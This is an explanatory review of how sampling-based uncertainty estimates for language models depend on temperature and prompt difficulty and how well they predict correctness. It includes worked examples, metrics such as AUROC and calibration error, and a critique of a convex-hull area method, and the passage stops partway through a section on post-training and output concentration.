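# Sampling-based uncertainty estimates for language models: how they depend on prompt difficulty and temperature, and how well they predict correctness

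## Temperature, repeated samples and the meaning of uncertainty

A large language model answers a prompt one fragment of text at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves chance, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Sampling-based uncertainty estimates come from asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers disagree. Strong disagreement is taken as a warning that an answer may be wrong. The basic methods need no extra training, and some need only the text of the answers, which means they also work on commercial models whose internals are closed.

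Much of the current work builds on two papers from the University of Oxford, *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). Both compared the meanings of sampled answers instead of their wording. But disagreement among the answers also depends on factors that have little to do with the model's factual knowledge, including the temperature setting.

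### From scores to tokens

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, z. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the sampling temperature. Dividing the scores by a larger T shrinks the gaps between them and flattens the distribution, while a smaller T widens the gaps and favours the highest-scoring token.

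Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so A has probability 7.389/11.107, or 0.665. To draw a token, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1. It picks A if the number is below 0.665, B if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and C if it is above 0.910.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | Chance that two draws differ |
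|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.02 | 61% |

Entropy, in the fifth column, is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is: H = −sum_i p_i ln p_i. It is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, ln 3 or about 1.10 nats here, when all three are equally likely. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.)

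The scores are the same in every row, so the model's knowledge has not changed, but measured disagreement is about twice as high at T = 1 as at T = 0.5. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that, for any single choice among tokens, raising the temperature never lowers the entropy or changes the ranking of the tokens. An entropy reported without its temperature is therefore hard to interpret, and entropies measured at different temperatures are not comparable.

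Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token instead of sampling. Softmax sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature T shrinks, but T cannot be exactly zero because the formula divides by it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that software that accepts a temperature of 0 usually switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding. Even then, a hosted model may give different outputs for the same prompt, because the mix of requests on the server and small numerical differences can change the scores before the software picks a token.

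Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, selects tokens in order of probability until their total is at least p, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.8, the toy vocabulary keeps A and B at T = 1, with rescaled probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. At T = 0.5, token A's probability alone exceeds 0.8, so every draw gives A.

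### From tokens to answers

After choosing each token, the model adds it to the prompt and scores the whole vocabulary again, until the answer ends. One early draw can therefore affect every token after it. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count up to 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of just 20 tokens. That is too many to list, so researchers have to estimate the entropy of the full distribution from a handful of samples.

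When a model's token probabilities are available, the probability of a whole sampled answer can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before. This product tends to be lower for longer answers. If every token has probability 0.95, a five-token answer has probability 0.77 and a twenty-token answer has probability 0.36. The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities per token, which Farquhar and colleagues did while conceding that it has little theoretical justification.

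*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) reports that common inference software, including vLLM and OpenAI's interface, typically returns log-probabilities computed at T = 1, whatever temperature the user chose for sampling. A score that combines these log-probabilities with the sampled answers can therefore pair answers drawn at a low temperature with probabilities that were not adjusted for it.

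A higher temperature can make whole answers less varied, even though it makes each token more varied. Mattei and Loureiro built an example with two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is close to a coin flip; after a 0, it is almost certainly another 0. At T = 0.1 the first token is 1 in about 60% of runs, so most runs reach the coin flip. At T = 0.5 only 52% do, and the entropy of the pair drops from 1.077 to 1.053 nats. The effect is small and the model is a toy. Whether real language models behave this way is an open question, so the effect of temperature on the variety of whole answers needs to be measured rather than assumed.

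### Spread, uncertainty and error

Output variability, uncertainty about the answer and the chance of being wrong are easy to confuse. Output variability is how much a model's answers differ when it runs repeatedly under given settings. Uncertainty about the answer is narrower and concerns whether the model's probability is divided among competing answers. The chance of being wrong depends on the facts as well as on the model.

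Disagreement among sampled answers and the chance of error often rise together, which is why the method works. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the correct variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes G12D. They call such wrong and arbitrary answers "confabulations".

Variation across samples is an imperfect sign of uncertainty or error. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, a model that alternates between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" varies its wording without being uncertain about the answer. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception can repeat it in every sample and be wrong every time. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to name a desert animal, for which samples can include camels, scorpions and lizards without any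 being wrong.

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, when several answers are reasonable and more knowledge would not reduce them to one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more training or a search could supply. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, contrast "Who won the championship in 2024?", which does not specify a championship, with a clear question about an obscure fact. A system should respond to the first by asking which championship the user means, and to the second by hedging or looking the fact up.

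Real questions are often ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) uses AmbigQA, a collection of search-style questions, over half of which have more than one reading. One is about the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust, which is granite for the continents and mafic rock for the ocean floor. Another of the paper's examples, whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages, is a clear enough question, but the evidence conflicts.

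The two-way split fits language imperfectly. Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, but a follow-up question can remove an ambiguity in seconds. Goloburda and colleagues therefore separate ambiguous prompts from clear prompts with several correct answers. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) call the split too crude for language models because it does not locate the stage of generation at which the variation enters. They prefer to sort uncertainty by its source in the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities or the decoding. Their scheme is more useful to an engineer, but a user still needs to know whether the model lacks the answer or the prompt allows several.

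### Testing a score against correctness

Discrimination and calibration are two different measures of how good an uncertainty score is. Discrimination is how reliably the score assigns higher uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 70% of answers given with 70% confidence should be right.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. For example, if three right answers have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.5 and 0.9, there are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong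 answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.5 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

AUROC uses only the order of the scores. Suppose a different method gives the right answers confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and the wrong ones 0.96 and 0.95. The AUROC is 1 because every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. But the average confidence is 97% and only 60% of the answers are right, so it would be badly misleading to treat the scores as probabilities of being correct.

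Expected calibration error (ECE) measures that gap. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. With bins 0.1 wide, all five answers fall into the top bin and the ECE is 0.37. A method that assigned 0.6 to every answer would have an ECE of zero but could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

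Ou and colleagues found the same mismatch when they tested semantic entropy, the entropy of a model's answers after grouping them by meaning, with a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on trivia questions. The AUROC was fair, at about 0.70, but the ECE was very poor, at 0.66. Entropy is not a probability, so its calibration error depends on how the tester maps it onto a scale from 0 to 1. The share of samples that agree with the most common answer looks more like a probability, but it is coarse, since with two samples it can only be 0.5 or 1. For this reason, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses only AUROC to evaluate its scores.

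*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that calibration has been studied less than discrimination in meaning-based methods. The limited evidence suggests that calibration depends on how a model was trained. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, had well-calibrated sampling-based confidence on question answering. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning broke this calibration, as did having the model reason step by step before answering.

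A rejection curve is closer to what a user would notice, because it shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as a system withholds the most uncertain ones. In the first example above, accuracy starts at 60%. Dropping the answer with an uncertainty of 0.9 raises it to 75%. Dropping the one at 0.6 lowers it to 67%, because that answer was right, and dropping the one at 0.5 raises it to 100%. Farquhar and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it, AURAC, which also depends heavily on the model's initial accuracy. The prediction–rejection ratio corrects for this by dividing the improvement over random rejection by the improvement that a perfect ranking would bring, so 0 means the ranking is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect.

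Goloburda and colleagues used that ratio to test uncertainty estimates on questions with several correct answers. They rewrote each of 539 questions in two matched versions, one with a single correct answer and one that accepted any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"). All 16 methods did worse on the questions with several answers. Averaged over five models, the ratio fell from 0.589 to 0.429 for semantic entropy and from 0.611 to 0.262 for confidence that the model states in words.

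The spread of sampled answers also doesn't show what caused it. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues used semantic entropy from Llama-3.1-8B to separate ambiguous questions in AmbigQA from unambiguous ones, the AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance. Nahum and colleagues instead had a model list possible readings of the prompt and measured how varied they were. Across three benchmarks, this method reached an AUROC of 0.63, against 0.61 for the best methods that compare answers. It takes less computation because it generates no answers, but it is still a weak detector of ambiguity.

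### The procedure in order

The details differ between studies, but most follow the same sequence. The settings below are those of Farquhar and colleagues for sentence-length answers.

1. Choose the model, the prompt and the decoding settings. They used a temperature of 1 with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50.
2. Run the same prompt several times, changing only the random seed. They drew ten answers per question.
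3. Choose the scored answer, the one whose correctness will count. They generated it separately at a temperature of 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best attempt.
4. Compare the sampled answers with one another. They had another language model, GPT-3.5, judge whether two answers implied each other in the context of the question.
5. Turn the comparison into a single number, such as an entropy or a share of agreement.
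6. Check the scored answer against a reference answer and mark it right or wrong. The mark belongs to an answer drawn at 0.1, while the uncertainty score describes ten answers drawn at 1.
7. Repeat for many questions, 400 from each dataset in their case, and compute AUROC, a rejection curve or, if the scores are meant as probabilities, the calibration error.

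## The spread of answers to easy, moderate and confusing prompts at four temperatures

*Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models Through Convex Hull Analysis* (Catak and Kuzlu, 2024) reports an early experiment on how prompt difficulty and temperature affect the spread of a model's answers. Catak and Kuzlu gave prompts they had labelled easy, moderate or confusing to three commercial models (Google's Gemini-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o) and collected repeated answers at temperatures of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. They measured the spread of the answers as a single number but did not check whether it predicted correctness. They concluded that the spread grows with temperature and with the complexity of the prompt, but their tables and formulas support only part of that conclusion.

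### From answers to an area

The method turns each answer into a point on a plane and measures the area that the points cover.

1. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that serve as coordinates. Texts with similar content tend to get similar coordinates.
2. Principal component analysis (PCA) cuts the coordinates down to two. It finds the two directions in which this particular set of answers varies most and discards the rest.
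3. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups points that lie close together. A cluster starts where at least three points fall within a set radius, and it grows for as long as it finds enough points within reach. DBSCAN labels any point outside the clusters as noise.
4. The program draws a convex hull around each cluster. This is the smallest polygon without dents that contains all the cluster's points, like a rubber band stretched around pins. The program adds up the areas and ignores the noise points.

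For a prompt p at temperature t, the score is therefore

A(p, t) = sum_c Area(ConvexHull(c))

where c runs over the clusters. A larger area is supposed to mean more uncertainty.

The formula gives identical answers a score of zero, as it should. But it would also give zero to ten answers with unrelated meanings if no three of them were close together, because DBSCAN would treat them all as noise. The program also returns zero whenever it has fewer than ten answers, so a prompt that a model mostly failed to answer would be scored as having no uncertainty.

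The area depends only on the outermost points of each cluster, not on how many answers lie between them. Extra samples tend to enlarge it, so scores are hard to compare unless the number of answers is the same. Catak and Kuzlu don't report that number.

### What the three models scored

These are the mean areas for each model and prompt type:

| Model | Prompts | T = 0.25 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.75 | T = 1.0 |
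|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | Easy | 0.39 | 1.50 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| | Moderate | 0.31 | 1.23 | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| | Confusing | 0.42 | 2.25 | 5.43 | 7.80 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Easy | 0.70 | 1.98 | 2.47 | 2.70 |
| | Moderate | 1.20 | 1.88 | 2.13 | 2.28 |
| | Confusing | 1.25 | 4.66 | 8.00 | 8.93 |
| GPT-4o | Easy | 0.29 | 1.29 | 1.65 | 2.22 |
| | Moderate | 0.30 | 1.03 | 2.02 | 2.06 |
| | Confusing | 0.20 | 1.48 | 2.26 | 3.19 |

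The mean area in every row rises with each increase in temperature. From the lowest temperature to the highest, Gemini-Pro's mean grows about sixfold for easy prompts, from 0.39 to 2.55, and about nineteenfold for confusing prompts, from 0.42 to 7.80. GPT-4o's mean rises from 0.29 to 2.22 for easy prompts and from 0.20 to 3.19 for confusing ones. Doubling all the distances between points quadruples the area, so a nineteenfold increase in area corresponds to distances a little over four times as long.

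At a temperature of 0.25, the score barely separates the prompt types. Gemini-Pro's means for easy and confusing prompts are almost equal, and its median is higher for easy prompts (0.45) than for confusing ones (0.16), the reverse of the expected order. GPT-4o's mean is lowest for confusing prompts. Only GPT-3.5-turbo has a clear gap between easy and confusing prompts, but its moderate prompts score nearly as high as its confusing ones.

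At temperatures of 0.5 and above, confusing prompts have a higher mean score than easy ones in all three models. The scores still overlap because they vary widely between prompts. At a temperature of 1, for example, Gemini-Pro's confusing prompts have a mean of 7.80 and a standard deviation of 5.73. If the scores for each prompt type roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen confusing prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen easy one about 94% of the time for GPT-3.5-turbo, 82% for Gemini-Pro and 75% for GPT-4o. These percentages are equivalent to AUROCs, with the prompt's label in place of the answer's correctness.

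Moderate prompts have a lower mean uncertainty than easy ones in nine of the twelve comparisons across models and temperatures, including all three models at a temperature of 1. This contradicts Catak and Kuzlu's statement that moderate prompts produced more uncertainty. Most of the gaps are small compared with the variation between prompts, so the safest reading is that the score cannot distinguish easy prompts from moderate ones.

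The GPT-4o row for moderate prompts may also contain an error. At a temperature of 1, its standard deviation is 0.0003, compared with 0.71 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 1.05 for Gemini-Pro. Different prompts seem unlikely to produce nearly identical areas. A separate table of clusters gives the same model and prompt type an average area of 2.80 per cluster, which cannot be right if the total area averages 2.06. If 2.80 is correct, GPT-4o's moderate prompts score above its easy ones after all.

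Catak and Kuzlu also contradict themselves about GPT-4o. In their observations, they write that it performed consistently better than the other two models in terms of uncertainty. In their conclusion, they write that "GPT-4" had consistently higher uncertainty than the others, and they treat this as a sign that it can produce a wider range of responses. The table supports the first statement in that GPT-4o has the lowest mean area of the three models in all twelve combinations of prompt type and temperature. However, a smaller area is not necessarily better, because a model that repeats the same mistake every time also has a small area.

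### A radius that grows with temperature

The comparison across temperatures has a more serious problem. Catak and Kuzlu set DBSCAN's radius to 0.25 × t × 4, which equals the temperature t. The radius rises from 0.25 at the lowest temperature to 1.0 at the highest, so the method of measuring spread changes along with the spread itself.

Suppose twelve answers lie on a regular grid, four across and three down, with neighbouring points 0.4 apart, and the answers stay fixed while the temperature entered into the formula changes. At a temperature of 0.25, no point has a neighbour within the radius, so DBSCAN labels all twelve as noise and the score is zero. At 0.5, each point's nearest neighbours are within the radius, so all twelve form one cluster with an area of 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96.

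For a fixed set of answers, a wider radius adds points to clusters that were previously treated as noise and merges separate clusters. Both usually enlarge the total area. Some of the rise in the table therefore probably comes from the measure itself, though we can't tell how much from the published averages. Some of it is probably real too, since a higher temperature makes token choice more random. Recomputing the areas with one radius for all four temperatures would separate the two effects.

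The area can also fall as the temperature rises. For "Is a broken clock right if it tells the right time twice a day?", the only prompt the paper follows individually, the area rises from 1.31 at a temperature of 0.25 to 5.02 and 6.55 at the next two temperatures, then falls to 5.76 at a temperature of 1.

Comparisons between prompt types or between models at the same temperature avoid the problem, because they use the same radius. The experiment's most dependable finding is therefore that confusing prompts have larger areas at temperatures of 0.5 and above, and its least dependable is how steeply the areas grow with temperature.

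### Prompt categories, answer length and lost dimensions

Even at a fixed temperature, it's unclear what makes the confusing prompts different. Catak and Kuzlu give no rule for sorting the prompts into three types, and they don't report how often people agreed with the labels or how often models answered each type correctly. They also don't state the number of prompts, but their average cluster counts are consistent with 35 easy, 27 moderate and 29 confusing prompts. For example, Gemini-Pro's average of 1.5142 clusters per easy prompt is 53 divided by 35.

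The paper's example of a confusing prompt is the broken-clock question. The three sample answers printed with it respond to a different puzzle, about whether the rule that all rules have exceptions has an exception itself, so two prompts were evidently mixed up in the table. Both puzzles allow several defensible replies, so a wide spread of answers may reflect the openness of the question, as with the request to name a desert animal, rather than a lack of knowledge. An obscure factual question with a single answer would be difficult in a different way, and the experiment doesn't separate the two kinds of difficulty.

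Answer length could also account for part of the gap. A prompt such as "Explain the process of photosynthesis in detail", which the paper uses to illustrate its method, invites several paragraphs, while another might need only a sentence. Longer answers require more random draws, so two of them have more chances to differ in wording, emphasis or detail without disagreeing about any fact. An embedding of the whole answer can reflect all of these differences. Catak and Kuzlu don't report answer lengths, so readers can't tell whether confusing prompts drew replies that were longer or varied more in length.

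The two-dimensional projection also discards information. Two answers that differ only in a direction PCA drops land on the same point. PCA chooses new axes for every prompt and temperature, and the paper doesn't report how much of the variation the two axes kept. The projection loses more when answers vary in many directions than when they vary in only two, so it could understate the spread for the most open questions.

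*Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the area score for its two-dimensional projection and for ignoring the distance between clusters. The second objection matters most when a model's samples are split between two definite answers. A model that names the KRAS variant G12C in half its samples and G12D in the other half could produce two tight clusters with almost no total area, and the score would be close to zero however far apart the clusters were. In the 2024 experiment, this would have affected Gemini-Pro most, because its answers to confusing prompts formed 2.24 clusters on average, compared with about 1.07 for the two OpenAI models.

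### Correctness and the medical follow-up

Catak and Kuzlu did not mark answers as right or wrong and left accuracy to future work. Their experiment therefore measures only how much the outputs vary. It gives no AUROC and no basis for choosing an area above which a system should withhold an answer.

Later studies tested whether related geometric scores predict correctness. Phillips and colleagues drew a single hull around all the answers, in more than two dimensions, and used the logarithm of its volume as the score. With GPT-4o mini, the score's AUROC was 0.77 on TriviaQA, against 0.75 for semantic entropy. It was 0.68 on K-QA, a set of real patients' questions, where semantic entropy was at chance, and 0.61 on another medical set. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, dropped both the projection and the clustering and also found that wider spread tended to accompany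 wrong answers.

These results make it plausible that the geometry of a set of answers gives some information about errors. They don't validate the 2024 area score, which neither team included in its comparison. Both teams also sampled only at a temperature of 1. Phillips and colleagues expected their volume to grow with temperature but did not check, because testing even one more temperature would have doubled the computation.

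*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the area score alongside other methods that need only the text of the answers.

Catak, Kuzlu and colleagues (2026) also applied their method to LLM-CXR, a model that answers questions about medical images, in *Improving medical diagnostics with vision-language models*. They generated answers to the same prompt at different temperatures and again found high uncertainty at the higher settings. The abstract reports no test of whether answers with larger areas were more often wrong, so it supports only the same conclusion as the first experiment, that answers vary more at higher temperatures.

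Xu, in *Uncertainty Estimation in Large Vision Language Models for Automated Radiology Report Generation*, compared 16 uncertainty scores with six measures of report quality for four models that write chest X-ray reports. For several models the correlation was between 0.4 and 0.6, so the scores are useful but far from reliable for judging any single report.

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (2026) tested a filter that withholds answers to questions about radiology images when semantic entropy is too high. Semantic entropy is calculated here from the share of sampled answers with each meaning. With a threshold of 0.3, accuracy on the remaining questions rose from 51.7% to 76.3% for GPT-4o and from 54.8% to 63.8% for GPT-4.1.

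## How much variation comes from the task, the model and chance

Two answers can differ because the prompts differ, because different models wrote them, or because the same model sampled different tokens for the same prompt. Sampling-based uncertainty estimates rely on this last kind of difference, so it matters how large it is and what else affects it.

### Prompts, models and repeated runs

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured all three sources of variation in one experiment, reported in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They gave ten prompts to 12 models and ran each combination 100 times, for 12,000 responses. The models ranged from the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all at their providers' default settings. Every prompt asked the model to list uses for a plastic bottle, as a test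 of creativity. One prompt was a plain instruction, five used prompting techniques such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and four changed only the phrasing, order, format or spelling.

An automated scorer rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings within each response. They also counted the ideas. For both measures they fitted a statistical model that splits the score of run r, by model m on prompt p, into parts:

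Y_mpr = μ + α_m + β_p + (αβ)_mp + ε_mpr

The overall average is μ. The next two terms are how far this model and this prompt each tend to be above or below that average, (αβ)_mp is the extra effect of pairing them, and ε_mpr is the change from run to run. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Each of the four terms after μ has a variance, and its share of the total is that variance divided by the sum of all four.

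| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Pairing of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

In one example of a pairing effect, Grok 4.1 ranked first for originality when the prompt cast it as a creative person, but 11th of 12 when the prompt called for step-by-step thinking.

These shares depend on which prompts and models were tested. Three of the prompts had average originality scores between 3.81 and 3.89, while the other seven were between 3.46 and 3.63. With only those seven, prompts would have accounted for a much smaller share of the variation.

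A factor that accounts for a small share of the variance can still have a large effect. Prompts account for only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, yet the creative-person prompt cut the average from 58 to 20. The models differed far more, from an average of 11 ideas for Mistral Nemo to 158 for GPT-5.2.

The run-to-run variation is also spread unevenly across the models. The published standard deviations imply that GPT-5.1 alone accounts for about 61% of the run-to-run variance in the number of ideas, and two versions of Qwen 3 for another 32%. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.1 listed an average of 216 ideas with a standard deviation of 132, while Gemini 3 Pro listed an average of 13 with a standard deviation of under 3. The 33.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to any single model.

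Repeated runs account for a low share of the variation in originality partly because a response's score is the mean over all its ideas. Averaging removes much of the chance variation in individual ideas, so the 10.6% figure probably understates how much single ideas vary between runs.

Haase and colleagues also point out that their "model" share includes each provider's default temperature and hidden instructions, and that the run-to-run share may include effects of server load. They expect the shares to differ for coding or mathematics. Since the task has no right answer, the experiment can't show how this variation relates to error.

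### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did measure variation against right answers. They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer over many runs, and variance is how much single runs depart from that average. They define error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, added up over a set of questions:

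incoherence = sum_i variance(q_i) / sum_i error(q_i)

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average.

One way to calculate this for a multiple-choice question is the Brier score. It compares the probability the model gives each option with the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, and adds up the squared differences. Suppose a model picks a single option on each run:

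| Behaviour over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right in 50% of runs, otherwise one wrong option | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right in 90% of runs, otherwise one wrong option | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row has the highest incoherence, although its answers vary much less than those of the model above it. Incoherence describes only a model's errors, not how much its answers vary overall, so a reliable model scores high if its rare errors are random.

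Most of the paper's multiple-choice results use a different formula, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The Brier version gave the same overall pattern.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on tasks including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and SWE-bench (repairing real software). They ran each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and ran each set three times, so the variance on those tasks includes the effect of changing the prompt as well as chance.

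### Hard questions and long reasoning

These models write out their reasoning before they answer. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by the average length of that reasoning and found that incoherence rose with length for every model. Accuracy fell with length too, so the questions with longer reasoning were also harder, and this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

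When the runs on each question were split at that question's median reasoning length, the longer half had much higher incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both halves. On SWE-bench, splitting by number of actions gave the same result. Question difficulty can't explain this, because both halves cover the same questions.

Unusually long reasoning looks more like a result of inconsistency than a cause of it. The researchers did not assign the lengths, and a run may be long because the model kept switching between answers. In a further test, they did control the amount of reasoning by raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer. This improved accuracy and slightly lowered incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

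Model size had mixed effects on incoherence. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. On the easiest questions, incoherence also fell as model size increased. On the hardest questions, bias shrank faster than variance, so incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

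Repeated sampling reveals only inconsistent errors. If the Qwen3 pattern is general, a larger model's remaining mistakes would therefore be easier to catch by sampling than a smaller model's on hard questions, and more difficult to catch on easy ones. This is a prediction, because Hägele and colleagues did not test an uncertainty score. When they averaged the probabilities from several o4-mini answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same.

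### Entropy in right and wrong reasoning

Entropy within a single answer is another possible measure of uncertainty. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested whether this entropy is lower when the reasoning is correct. They used small Qwen3 models to draw 1,024 reasoning traces per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, then averaged the entropy of the next-token distribution over all the tokens in each trace.

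They always calculated this entropy from the model's original scores, before dividing by the temperature, so the flattening described in the first section can't raise it directly. The entropy still rose with temperature, because sampling at a higher temperature picks unlikely tokens more often, and the text after an unlikely token is harder to predict.

The difficulty levels were based on the model's own accuracy at two temperatures. The model often solved easy questions at both temperatures and solved medium ones less often at both. It occasionally solved hard questions at one temperature but never at the other, and it never solved impossible ones at either.

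On easy and medium questions from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the entropy of Qwen3-4B's wrong traces rose much faster with temperature than that of its correct traces. Correct traces had lower entropy than wrong ones at high temperatures but higher entropy at low temperatures. A filter that discards high-entropy traces could therefore make results worse at low temperatures, even on easy questions.

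On a hard question, only two of the 1,024 traces were correct, and their entropy was not always lower than that of the wrong traces. Two traces are too few to establish a general rule for hard questions, but they show that correct reasoning does not always have low entropy. The competition-wide pattern hid this because easy questions supplied most of the correct traces. Wu and colleagues conclude that uncertainty alone is not enough to identify correct answers on hard questions.

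Their boundary between hard and impossible questions also depends partly on chance. On another question, the model succeeded twice in 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and never at 0.9. If its true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, 1,024 attempts would still all fail about 14% of the time.

Some of the effect of temperature seems real. After a check of the reasoning removed lucky guesses, drawing 13,312 traces at a single temperature solved no more problems than drawing 1,024. Spreading the traces over many temperatures solved two more of the competition's 30 problems, a gain of 6.7 percentage points.

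### Different models at the same temperature

The same temperature can produce very different amounts of variation in different models. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, gave three models a word-association test, in which the model replies to a cue word with the first words that come up. They used 490 cues and ran each 100 times at four temperatures. For comparison, they took answers from an existing collection in which about 100 people had responded to each cue. This is the average number of different first answers per cue:

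| Respondent | T = 0.3 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 6.8 | 16.5 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 14.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| People | 38.4 | | | |

Qwen varies less at a temperature of 2 than Mistral does at 0.3. For the cue "beach" at a temperature of 1, Qwen answered "sand" all 100 times, while Llama gave four different answers and Mistral gave 17. Human participants gave 30 different answers, with 47% saying "sand".

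Qwen's top-scoring word must usually be so far ahead of the rest that even doubling the temperature leaves it dominant. The task has no right answer, so this consistency is not evidence of correctness. Qwen did tend to give the words that people give most often, but because all its answers in one case were "sand", they don't show the range of reasonable replies.

A limit on disagreement chosen for one model can be useless for another. For example, a rule that flagged any cue with more than five different answers at a temperature of 1 would flag most of Mistral's cues and none of Qwen's. The three commercial models in Catak and Kuzlu's study also had different spreads at the same temperature.

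Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that size explains the contrast, as Qwen has about four times as many parameters as the others. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the three models also come from different companies with different training methods, and only Qwen was stored at reduced numerical precision.

### How later training narrows the answers

Training is a strong candidate for explaining this variation. Developers give a base model further training, often called alignment tuning or post-training, to make it follow instructions and answer helpfully.

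Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how this changes the choices open to a model at each step. Their measure is the branching factor:

B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy of the whole output and N is its length in tokens. It converts entropy into an equivalent number of equally likely choices per token. A single draw from the three-token vocabulary in the first section has an entropy of 0.83 nats at T = 1, which gives a branching factor of about 2.3.

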